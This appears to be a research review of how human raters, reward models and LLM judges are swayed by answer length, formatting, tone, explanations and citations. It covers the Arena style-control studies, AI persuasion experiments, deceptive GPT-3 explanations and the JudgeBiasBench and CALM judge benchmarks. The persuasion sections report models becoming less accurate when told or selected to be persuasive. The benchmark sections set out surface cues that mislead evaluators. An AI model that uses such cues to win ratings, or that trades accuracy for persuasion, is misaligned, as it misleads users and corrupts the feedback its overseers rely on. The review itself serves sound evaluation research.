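Paid workers judge what researchers show them, but Arena's users ask their own questions and vote for whichever answer they like. The votes determine each model's rank, so the site's operators have tried to work out how much of a model's success comes from style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method. An ordinary ranking gives each model a strength, β, and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

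P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βA − βB + γz)))

For length, z starts as (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), which the researchers then rescale so that they can compare features. A 20-token difference gives 0.02 before rescaling when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. The researchers estimate the weight γ from the votes. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, γ is positive, and a model that won because its answers were longer gets a lower β.

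Length had a weight of 0.249 in 2024, and no formatting feature, such as lists or bold type, had a weight above 0.031. With controls for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji count and five tone labels to the regression, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to assign the labels. They fitted the regression with and without the earlier controls.

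| Feature | Weight with length and formatting | Weight without them |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
| Number of emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Every answer has exactly one tone label, so the tone weights are meaningful only relative to each other. A very positive tone has a higher weight than a neutral one, but the gap shrinks from 0.088 to 0.054 once the regression includes length and formatting. More than a third of the apparent advantage of a very positive tone was therefore associated with length and formatting. Emoji had almost no effect. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank after the correction, and Claude 3.7 rose.

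Tone appears to have a much larger effect in the raw votes than the weights imply. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. If 10% of answers are very positive and 40% are neutral, and rescaling means dividing by the standard deviation, the weights imply that changing a neutral answer to a very positive one would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. The other 11 or so percentage points must come from other differences, such as which models write cheerfully and how long their answers are.

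Chen and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational and that positive tone may correlate with quality. If so, even voters who ignore tone could favor very positive answers. If these voters always pick the correct answer when only one is correct, and otherwise choose at random, a very positive answer beats a neutral one with probability ½ + (p − q)/2, where p and q are the probabilities that the very positive and neutral answers are correct. To win 64% of the time, very positive answers would have to be correct about 27 percentage points more often than neutral ones. A gap that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the result.

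LMArena, which ran the site at the time, published sample answers for each label, and they differ in content as well as tone. The "negative" sample scolds the user for including an unnecessary detail, then says that a girl with three brothers, each of whom has two sisters, has seven sisters herself, when she has one. The "very negative" sample correctly tells a user that nobody ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, and calls the question nonsense. The "very positive" sample is long and full of emoji, and it ends with a list of sources. A vote between the "negative" sample and a friendlier answer with the right number would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of tone.

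Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The researchers suspect that some users ask for negativity, with prompts such as "Roast me". An average over all prompts can therefore hide opposite preferences. An average over all voters can too, so in *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 active Arena users.

### Citations in Search Arena's votes

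Supporting and irrelevant citations had almost the same weight in the Search Arena votes (see the first section). Miroyan and colleagues also counted citations to pages that contradict the claim, and found no significant effect on votes. The sample was small, so these citations may slightly reduce an answer's chance of winning, but there's no sign of a large reduction.

With the number of citations held constant, answers that linked to technical sites, community blogs and social media tended to get more votes, while answers that linked to Wikipedia tended to get fewer. The voters' preference may have been reasonable. In one comparison about sports news, the rejected answer cited Wikipedia, while the other cited a news outlet with more recent information.

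In one experiment, the researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on the ordinary Arena, with inline citations turned off. Neither version had a significant lead over 544 votes. The search version won 143, the other won 156, and the rest were ties. On factual questions, however, voters preferred the search version (p = 0.012). Since the citations were hidden, something in the text itself must have appealed to them. It may have been accuracy, but the researchers point out that answers from the web usually have more precise figures, dates and names, which would also impress someone who checked none of them.

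Voters' preference for long answers is also weaker on factual questions, where the weight for length was 0.156, less than half its value over all questions. Someone who wants a date or a name presumably has less use for a long answer.

### What votes can show about accuracy

To check whether people were voting at random, Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the answer pairs. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random voting. Where they disagreed, some users may have missed an error, and others may have known better than the experts what they wanted. Telling these cases apart requires an independent answer key, and even then a vote for a wrong answer doesn't prove that the voter believed it.

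Showing that a feature of an answer causes people to rate it higher requires an experiment. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, and the same approach would work for tone and sources. Arena could use matched answers like those in the previous section. If wrong answers got more votes when they had a cheerful tone or an irrelevant source, voters would be rewarding persuasion over accuracy.

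## Measuring what evidence and emotion do to belief and decisions

People tend to vote for answers that match what they already believe, so an answer can win votes without changing anyone's mind. An answer that does change minds can make decisions worse, because some persuasive answers are false. Researchers therefore measure belief by asking people what they think before and after they read something. They measure decisions by giving people questions with known answers and counting how many people get them right with a chatbot's help.

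That count needs some care. Suppose a chatbot answers yes-or-no questions, and readers either accept its answer or choose the opposite. Then:

Share of correct decisions = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − W)

Here p is the share of the chatbot's answers that are right, R is the share of right answers that readers accept, and W is the share of wrong answers that they accept. If confident wording raises R and W by the same d percentage points, the share of correct decisions changes by d × (2p − 1) points. When the chatbot is right 80% of the time, a 10-point rise in acceptance increases correct decisions by 6 points, although readers are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When it is right 40% of the time, the same rise reduces correct decisions by 2 points. The gap between R and W is a better sign than the share of correct decisions that readers are using evidence, since trusting all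 answers more doesn't widen it.

### Moving opinions with facts, feelings and sheer information

Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tested whether factual or emotional arguments persuade people more on six disputed topics, including abortion, gun control and climate change. The arguments were replies to quoted posts on the debate site 4forums.com. Annotators had rated the replies from −5 (emotional) to 5 (factual), and the researchers kept only those that averaged at least 4 or at most −4. In a factual reply about the cost of executions, the writer points out that the room, table and straps are reusable and that the drugs cost Texas $86.08 per execution as of 2002. In an emotional reply, the writer argues that anyone who breaks into a home and threatens a family with rape and murder deserves serious injury.

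Mechanical Turk workers who had already taken a ten-item personality test used a slider from no to yes to answer a question such as "Should the death penalty be allowed?" They then read a factual exchange, an emotional exchange or a balanced summary of both sides from the website ProCon.org, and answered again with the text still in view. The table gives the average change in their answers.

| Text | People with extreme views | Everyone else |
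|---|---|---|
| Balanced summary | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Factual exchange | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Emotional exchange | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The balanced summaries moved people most, and the factual and emotional exchanges did not differ significantly. The spread of the scores suggests that any true difference between those two is smaller than about 0.15 points.

These averages are positive even for summaries that argue both sides, so they probably measure how far people moved the slider, not in which direction. The slider was precise to 0.01 points, so people would have moved it a little even if they had read nothing, and the experiment had no such group for comparison. The exchanges also differ in topic and politeness as well as emotion, so other differences could have cancelled out a real effect of emotion.

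To study personality, Lukin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a person would shift strongly towards one end of the slider, strongly towards the other, or not much. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both false alarms and missed cases. Adding all five personality traits raised F1 from 0.44 to 0.56 for emotional exchanges, from 0.46 to 0.49 for factual exchanges, and from 0.51 to 0.52 for balanced summaries. Openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness each helped predict the response to emotional exchanges, while only agreeableness helped with factual ones.

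The researchers conclude that open, conscientious and agreeable people are more convinced by emotional arguments, but their result doesn't show the direction of the effect. A gain in F1 shows only that a trait helps predict the response. F1 would rise just as much if conscientious people were unusually hard to persuade with emotional arguments.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger test with a proper control group. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Most then discussed an issue for two to ten turns with a language model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these people's final ratings and those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

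The model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt was only to be as persuasive as it could. The "information" prompt was to provide plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. The other six were to tell personal stories, to show that other people agreed, to appeal to the user's moral values ("moral reframing"), to draw out the user's views before arguing ("deep canvassing"), to argue as politicians do in Parliament, and to choose freely among all these methods.

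The information prompt moved opinions the most, by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt moved them only 1.37 points more than the basic prompt did, and moral reframing and deep canvassing moved them less than the basic prompt did. Storytelling is the closest of the prompts to an emotional appeal, and it moved opinions at least 0.9 points less than information did. However, a personal story need not be as harrowing as the antibiotics example about the child on the hospital ward.

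GPT-4o then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The correlation (0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99) is uncertain because there were only eight prompts, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers compared models and training methods.

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the most persuasive models became less accurate when given the most persuasive prompt.

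| Model | Accurate claims with the information prompt | Accurate claims with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

With the information prompt, GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts. A typical user therefore received roughly 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, rather than at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate.

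The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. Telling one model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In a stronger test, which compared conditions with the same number of claims, those with more false claims were not significantly more persuasive. The false claims were probably a by-product of having to produce 25 facts in a few minutes, which leaves a model short of true ones.

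An answer can therefore look better supported while becoming less accurate. The prompt had asked for high-quality evidence, so a developer who tells a model to back up its answers could get the same result. Selecting replies for their effect on belief also reduced accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion, then used it to pick the reply with the largest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. For two Llama models, this made conversations 2.32 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

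It is less clear how far this applies to someone rating a single answer, because a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. The issues were also political, so nobody could score the participants' final opinions as right or wrong.

### Explanations for true and false claims

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) took 28 news headlines, each known to be true or false, and had GPT-3 complete the sentences "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…" for each one. The explanation that supported the correct verdict counted as honest, and the other as deceptive. Participants rated how true a headline was from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict with or without the explanation, and could then change their rating. The analysis covers 11,780 ratings of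 headlines by 589 people and a parallel set of 12,200 ratings of trivia statements.

A wrong verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these shifts by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, so most of the total effect came from the verdict alone.

The paper's title refers to a different comparison, which was not preregistered. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible, as with fake news on social media. But they found no significant difference in sentiment, length, reading level or subjectivity between the honest and deceptive explanations. The limits of the rating scale seem at least as likely a reason. If someone rates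 a true headline 4 out of 5, that rating can rise by only one point after an honest explanation but can fall by three after a deceptive one.

The researchers also checked whether each explanation, if true, would actually support its verdict. Deceptive explanations that failed this test had a weaker effect. For example, "Antibiotics cure colds, because doctors prescribe millions of them" fails, while "Antibiotics cure colds, because colds come from bacteria and antibiotics kill bacteria" passes, although its premise is false. A careful reader can spot the first mistake from the text alone but needs outside knowledge to spot the second. Being careful may not be enough, since people who scored well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly less susceptible to deceptive explanations.

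Explanations can make people's judgment less clear even on matters of common sense, where everyone is supposed to be an expert. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 common-sense questions. One asks where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote a short argument for and another against the correct answer to each question, and did the same for one wrong answer. The argument against the bedroom was that many people share theirs. Such arguments contain no new evidence, since they only point to circumstances that would make the answer more or less likely. Five people then rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), seeing one argument or both. The table gives the average ratings for the 50 questions about social situations.

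| Argument shown | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| In favor | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

Every group that saw arguments separated correct answers from wrong ones less clearly than the group that saw none. For the other 50 questions, which test general knowledge, the gap between correct and wrong answers was 1.94 without arguments and 1.05 to 1.46 with them. Chatbot answers usually come with an argument in their favor, so raters mostly work under the conditions in the second row.

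Arguments in favor of correct answers lowered their ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues at length that an obvious answer is "plausible", people infer that it is only plausible. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so a difference between the two groups of raters may also have contributed. That difference can't explain the whole pattern, because ratings of wrong answers rose after arguments in favor and fell after arguments against.

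The researchers gave the same task to 17 language models. Arguments also changed the models' ratings, but an argument in favor raised their ratings of both correct and wrong answers. Arguments against the correct answer lowered the ratings that OpenAI's models gave it by about 1.7 points, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 for people.

### Decisions with explanations and with sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, collected ratings and decisions from the same people, so the two can be compared. In their preregistered experiment, 308 American adults answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with the help of a fictional chatbot called Theta. Theta was right on half the questions. Its answers came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links,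 or with both, and each participant saw each format once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap (points) | Rating of a wrong answer's justification (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 5.51 |
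| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 | 3.90 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 | 5.44 |

When answers came without an explanation or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. The rise for wrong answers has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is weak evidence on its own, but earlier studies of AI explanations also suggest that explanations make people accept more wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0, as one would expect if some people checked the sources.

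When an answer was wrong, people rated its justification higher if it had an explanation (5.51) than if it had sources (3.90). Yet they avoided the error only 17.2% of the time with the explanation, compared with 31.8% with the sources. They also gave explained answers almost the same score whether they were right (5.52) or wrong (5.51). A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to prefer the explanations, which did less to protect people from mistakes.

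People clicked a link on only 22% to 28% of the questions that had them. If everyone who didn't click ignored the links, those who did click must have become about 36 points less likely to accept a wrong answer, which is possible. In their comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it. But others said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers for having no links. So some readers used the links as evidence, while others treated them as an authority cue. The overall effect was good because the linked pages were accurate enough to expose Theta's errors. Ding and colleagues' random citations also raised trust, but they could not have exposed those errors.

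Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. The answer about Brazil was "yes", but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted these three answers less often than wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation. With only three such questions, other differences between the questions could be responsible. Still, the Brazil example shows how precise figures can help a reader who uses them, even when the writer meant them to support the wrong conclusion.

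In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found no sign that more persuasive explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's predictions. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

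People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. The increase seemed smaller with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

None of the explanations measurably improved accuracy. If predictions are right 70% of the time and people follow both right and wrong ones 10 points more often, accuracy should rise by 4 points. A smaller increase in reliance could have improved accuracy by too little for the experiment to detect. But when Marusich and colleagues separated right predictions from wrong ones, they found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Although this analysis was exploratory, the result fits the setting, because the explanations were based on the same table participants could already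 see, and participants had nothing else to check the explanations against.

### When checkable material helps

The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment had two advantages over the explanations. They were accurate, and they came from people with no stake in Theta's answer, so they could contradict it. ChatGPT had written each explanation to defend the answer it came with. A link without either advantage is likely to act as an authority cue, and even a link with both helps only the readers who open it.

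In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims each from professional fact-checking sites. An AI system gave a verdict and stated its certainty as a percentage. Depending on the group, it explained the verdict, explained its uncertainty, or gave no explanation. Every group could open the two documents behind the verdict on the same page, which made the evidence easier to consult. People had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

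Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. Those who also had an explanation used the documents less, but returned to them when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. People who trusted the system more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. A fluent explanation may therefore discourage checking in the people least inclined to check. The trust ratings can't establish this, because people may have come to trust the system after finding its explanations good.

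The setting also encouraged checking more than ordinary life does. Participants were there to assess claims, and the researchers had already chosen two relevant documents for each one. In a pilot where people judged whether the claims were true, some focused on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then asked instead about using the AI's verdict, so the main experiment doesn't measure how well people would have judged the claims from the evidence alone.

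Warren and colleagues removed the publishers' names from the documents, and participants tried to judge each source's reliability from the text. The participants' attempt was sensible, since the publisher is relevant to how much weight a page deserves.

How much sources improve decisions also depends on how often the chatbot is right. The next table gives the share of decisions that would be correct, calculated from Kim and colleagues' acceptance rates using the formula at the start of this section.

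| Chatbot is right | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| 75% of the time | 55.9% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 65.7% |
| 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

The calculation assumes that people would accept a chatbot's answers equally often however accurate it was, which is doubtful over the long run. The questions were also unusually hard, and the 3-point lead of explanations over sources in the bottom row is within the margin of error. Still, users gain more from simply trusting a chatbot when it is more accurate, so explanations that only build trust look better on average as accuracy rises.

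None of these experiments compared a real source with an emotional appeal and then measured decisions, such as whether to ask a doctor for antibiotics after reading about the child on the ward. Lukin and colleagues' emotional exchanges and Hackenburg and colleagues' storytelling prompt both concerned opinions. An emotional appeal could plausibly improve decisions when the answer is right and worsen them when it is wrong, as explanations did. If most answers were right, an average over both cases would hide the harm. Even in the bottom row of the table, people with only an explanation would accept about 83 of every 100 wrong answers, compared with 68 for people with only sources.

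## Testing LLM judges and reward models

Raters' preference for confident or well-presented answers can affect training only if the reward model learns it. An LLM judge can also introduce preferences that no rater had. Reward models and LLM judges are both far cheaper to test than people. One full run of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues took 15,195 requests and cost between $0.26 and $111, depending on the model.

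### Which cues sway reward models

Zhou and colleagues tested seven reward models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on JudgeBiasBench. This benchmark rewrites answers to remove a cue from the better one and add it to the worse one. The table gives each model's BSR, the percentage of its correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewrite. "Detail" means specific figures and technical terms, true or not, and "formatting" means headings, bold type and other features that make an answer look good.

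| Reward model | Tone | Authority | Assertiveness | Detail | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 6.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 22.2 | 12.5 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama) | 4.7 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 20.4 | 15.5 |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama) | 14.9 | 6.6 | 21.6 | 18.3 | 46.8 | 22.2 |
| Llama Base RM | 9.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 | 38.2 | 38.4 | 31.8 |
| Llama Instruct RM | 8.6 | 6.3 | 20.7 | 18.9 | 35.2 | 38.2 |
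| Tulu RM | 12.4 | 9.8 | 18.6 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 30.8 |
| GRM | 12.4 | 12.4 | 28.1 | 26.8 | 50.2 | 21.4 |
| Average | 9.8 | 7.7 | 17.6 | 19.0 | 36.2 | 24.6 |

In every model, formatting reversed at least three times as many correct verdicts as emotional tone did. For example, a cheerful tone would seldom reverse these reward models' correct verdict against an answer that says antibiotics cure colds, but a heading and a bold summary would do so more often.

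Part of the formatting effect may be legitimate, because good formatting can make an answer more useful. In one training pair that Zhou and colleagues show, the user writes "I want to argue with you", and the better answer offers a civil debate and asks for a topic. The formatted rewrite of the worse answer was a helpful guide to arguing well, so the filter discarded the pair.

Some pairs like this may remain in the benchmark. Two doctoral students checked 100 of its rewritten pairs and could see the original answers and the intended cue. They judged that the better answer was still better in all 12 pairs about tone, but in only 14 of the 16 about formatting. Even if one in eight formatting pairs has the wrong label and a model changed its verdict on every one of them, formatting would still cause more errors than tone, though the difference would be small for the two Skywork-V2 models. Because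 the students checked only 16 formatting pairs, the true share of wrong labels could be well above one in eight.

JudgeBiasBench tests one cue at a time, so it can't show whether the effects add up in an answer that combines several, such as the invented medical review.

The low figures for authority don't show whether the models ignore citations or distrust them, because the benchmark adds citations only to worse answers. The tests of gender and race show how much it can matter which answer is changed. In those tests, the benchmark adds an opening statement, such as "I am a woman", only to the better answer. These openings reversed between 15% and 55% of correct verdicts, more than tone did in any of the seven models.

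Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reward models have learned discriminatory associations. That may be right, but JudgeBiasBench has no neutral opening for comparison, such as "I am a software engineer". Lukassen and colleagues made that comparison with other models and found that the note about a software engineer changed about as many verdicts as notes about six disadvantaged groups. Some of the effect in JudgeBiasBench may therefore come from adding an irrelevant remark to the better answer, whatever the remark says.

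### Accurate models that are easy to sway

The next table can be used to check whether the most accurate reward model is also the hardest to sway. It shows accuracy before and after the rewrites, over all nine cues that apply to reward models, and how much the average reward gap between the better and worse answers shrank.

| Reward model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reduction in reward gap |
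|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 80.3% | 78.0% | 8% |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama) | 83.0% | 81.5% | 7% |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama) | 79.8% | 70.8% | 30% |
| Llama Base RM | 79.3% | 64.0% | 45% |
| Llama Instruct RM | 83.1% | 68.9% | 36% |
| Tulu RM | 80.3% | 67.4% | 40% |
| GRM | 79.8% | 68.7% | 45% |

Before the rewrites, Llama Instruct RM and the Llama version of Skywork-V2 were both about 83% accurate. The rewrites lowered the first model's accuracy by 14 percentage points and the second's by only 1.5. An ordinary accuracy test would have given the developer no reason to prefer either model.

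Zhou and colleagues attribute the Skywork-V2 models' smaller drops to larger and better-curated sets of preference pairs. The older Skywork v0.2 and its successor both build on Llama 3.1 8B, but v0.2 lost 9 points and its successor lost 1.5. The difference supports their explanation, though other parts of the training may also have changed between the two versions.

The reward gap matters because training uses the size of the reward, and a cue can change that size without changing which answer scores higher. For Llama Base RM, the average gap fell from 2.64 to 1.44. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, gaps of those sizes give the better answer a 93% and an 81% chance of being preferred, respectively. Models score on different scales, so only the percentage reductions in the gap are comparable between them.

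### LLM judges on the same pairs

Zhou and colleagues gave the same pairs to eleven LLM judges, nine of which are in the table. The last three in the table are models trained specifically to judge answers.

| LLM judge | Tone | Authority | Assertiveness | Detail | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.5 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 3.0 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 1.4 | 12.2 | 13.0 |
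| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 17.6 | 22.5 |
| o4-mini | 8.3 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 13.7 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3 | 20.9 | 23.3 | 15.9 | 42.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 22.3 | 28.2 | 35.3 | 45.5 | 41.1 | 66.0 |
| Selene-1-Mini | 20.6 | 21.6 | 43.8 | 25.9 | 47.9 | 23.9 |
| Auto-J-13B | 32.7 | 42.4 | 45.5 | 75.1 | 61.9 | 73.8 |
| Prometheus-7B | 51.4 | 62.5 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 51.2 |

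Formatting again did more damage than tone in every judge. Invented detail reversed fewer than 2% of the correct verdicts by the strongest general-purpose models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi-K2-Instruct, but three quarters of those by Auto-J-13B.

The researchers suggest that general-purpose models resist such cues because they are larger and know more, and that training a model to judge may teach it to rely on surface features. The specialised judges are small, so size alone could explain the difference. Selene has 8 billion parameters, which makes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a fairer comparison than Claude. Selene was slightly harder to sway over all twelve of the benchmark's biases (23.9% against 26.9%), but tone and assertiveness reversed nearly twice as many of its verdicts as of Qwen's. One comparison between models with different origins can't show what the specialised training contributed.

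They also report that reasoning models are steadier, naming Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they don't name, did about as well. Averaged over the nine cues that also apply to reward models, the BSR is 8.5% for Claude, 9.1% for Kimi, 12.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 14.1% for o4-mini. Both Skywork-V2 reward models score 11.4% on those cues, so a small reward model can be as steady as a much larger judge that writes out its reasoning.

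Random guessing, as well as bias, can produce a high BSR. A judge that chose every verdict at random would have a BSR of 50%, whatever the cue. JudgeLM-7B, one of the judges left out of the table, was right on only 53.4% of the original pairs, so guessing probably explains many of its changed verdicts. But it can't explain all of them, because 763 changed from correct to wrong and only 279 from wrong to correct.

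### An emotional tone on the better answer

Unlike JudgeBiasBench, CALM includes pairs in which the better answer has an emotional tone. Lukassen and colleagues ran CALM's pairs on five LLM judges from 2026 and two from 2024. They also tested eight typed decision models. These models read the question and both answers, as an LLM judge does, but return only a probability for each answer. Most are language models retrained for this purpose. At the median, they cost 37 times less than the 2026 LLM judges, so they may replace LLM judges for much of this work.

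To test the effect of citations, the researchers took pairs of answers from public preference datasets and added an invented source first to one answer, then to the other. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer.

| Judge | No tone | Tone on worse | Tone on better | No citation | Citation on worse | Citation on better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 18% | 59% | 94% | 27% |
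| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 42% | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 99% | 38% | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 99% | 27% | 67% | 89% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 99% | 30% | 67% | 88% | 31% |
| Typed decision models (median) | 99% | 100% | 42% | 66% | 81% | 41% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99% | 99% | 38% | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 82% | 71% | 59% | 47% | 65% |

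When the better answer had an emotional tone, the median accuracy of the 2026 LLM judges fell from 97% to 30%, well below chance. The same kinds of tone on the worse answer barely changed accuracy. If emotion simply won judges over, accuracy would have fallen when the worse answer had the emotional tone, not when the better one did.

Cheerful rewrites changed fewer of the judges' verdicts than rewrites in other tones did. On questions such as the price of a pen, a cheerful rewrite of the better answer left 56% of the 2026 judges' verdicts unchanged at the median, compared with 25% for a sad rewrite, 24% for a fearful one and 20% for an angry one.

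On this evidence, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's BSR of 5.5% for tone in JudgeBiasBench might have been far higher if the better answers had been the emotional ones.

The findings about the worse answer are less informative because the 2026 judges already rejected it about 97% of the time without any added tone. A slight preference for emotion would not have been enough to make them choose it. The pairs in JudgeBiasBench are harder to tell apart, and even good judges get about one in six wrong. Some verdicts on those pairs did shift towards the emotional answer, although random variation and changes introduced by the rewriting could explain the smallest rates.

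The judges may have marked answers down for being unclear as well as emotional, since an outburst can make a clear answer harder to follow. Lukassen and colleagues also point out that all their questions come with a reference answer, while many judging tasks have none, such as rating whether an explanation is helpful to a lay reader. In those tasks the judge has to estimate how a person would perceive the text, so tone may matter more and the results may not carry over.

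Results from the typed decision models give some evidence on whether lost clarity is the whole explanation. In one version of the test, the researchers asked them separately which answer was more helpful, relevant, accurate, deep, creative and detailed. Averaged over tones on both answers, an emotional tone lowered an answer's probability by 0.26 for helpfulness and by 0.25 for accuracy, although the rewrite was supposed to leave the facts alone. Only creativity fell much less, by 0.14. The models seem to have applied a low overall rating of the answer to every criterion, much as crowdworkers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* overlooked factual errors in assertive answers. But neither answer was more accurate than the other, so the models may have had no basis for choosing except an overall rating.

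The emotional answers in CALM are about arithmetic and school science, where a fearful tone doesn't help the reader. A judge that penalizes any emotional tone might also underrate a kind reply to an exhausted father, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### Invented citations and other signs of support

The 2026 judges also penalized answers with invented citations. Their median accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the citation was in the worse answer and fell to 31% when it was in the better one. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 59% to 94% in the first case and fell to 27% in the second, so it would look like an excellent judge on a benchmark that adds invented citations only to worse answers.

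GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only judge in the table that rewarded citations, which CALM had found judges generally do. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o already penalised them. The judges' training data are not public, so nobody outside the companies can say why this changed.

The judges may be right to distrust these citations, since all of them are invented and some, such as the Mandela quotation, are implausible. Adding invented quotations to the better answer changed the most verdicts, leaving 59% of the 2026 judges' verdicts unchanged, compared with 60% for books and 69% for web addresses. These results don't show that the judges dislike real sources. The four LLM judges in the study by Hou and colleagues favored answers with a wider variety of citations, and those citations came from working research assistants, not from a template.

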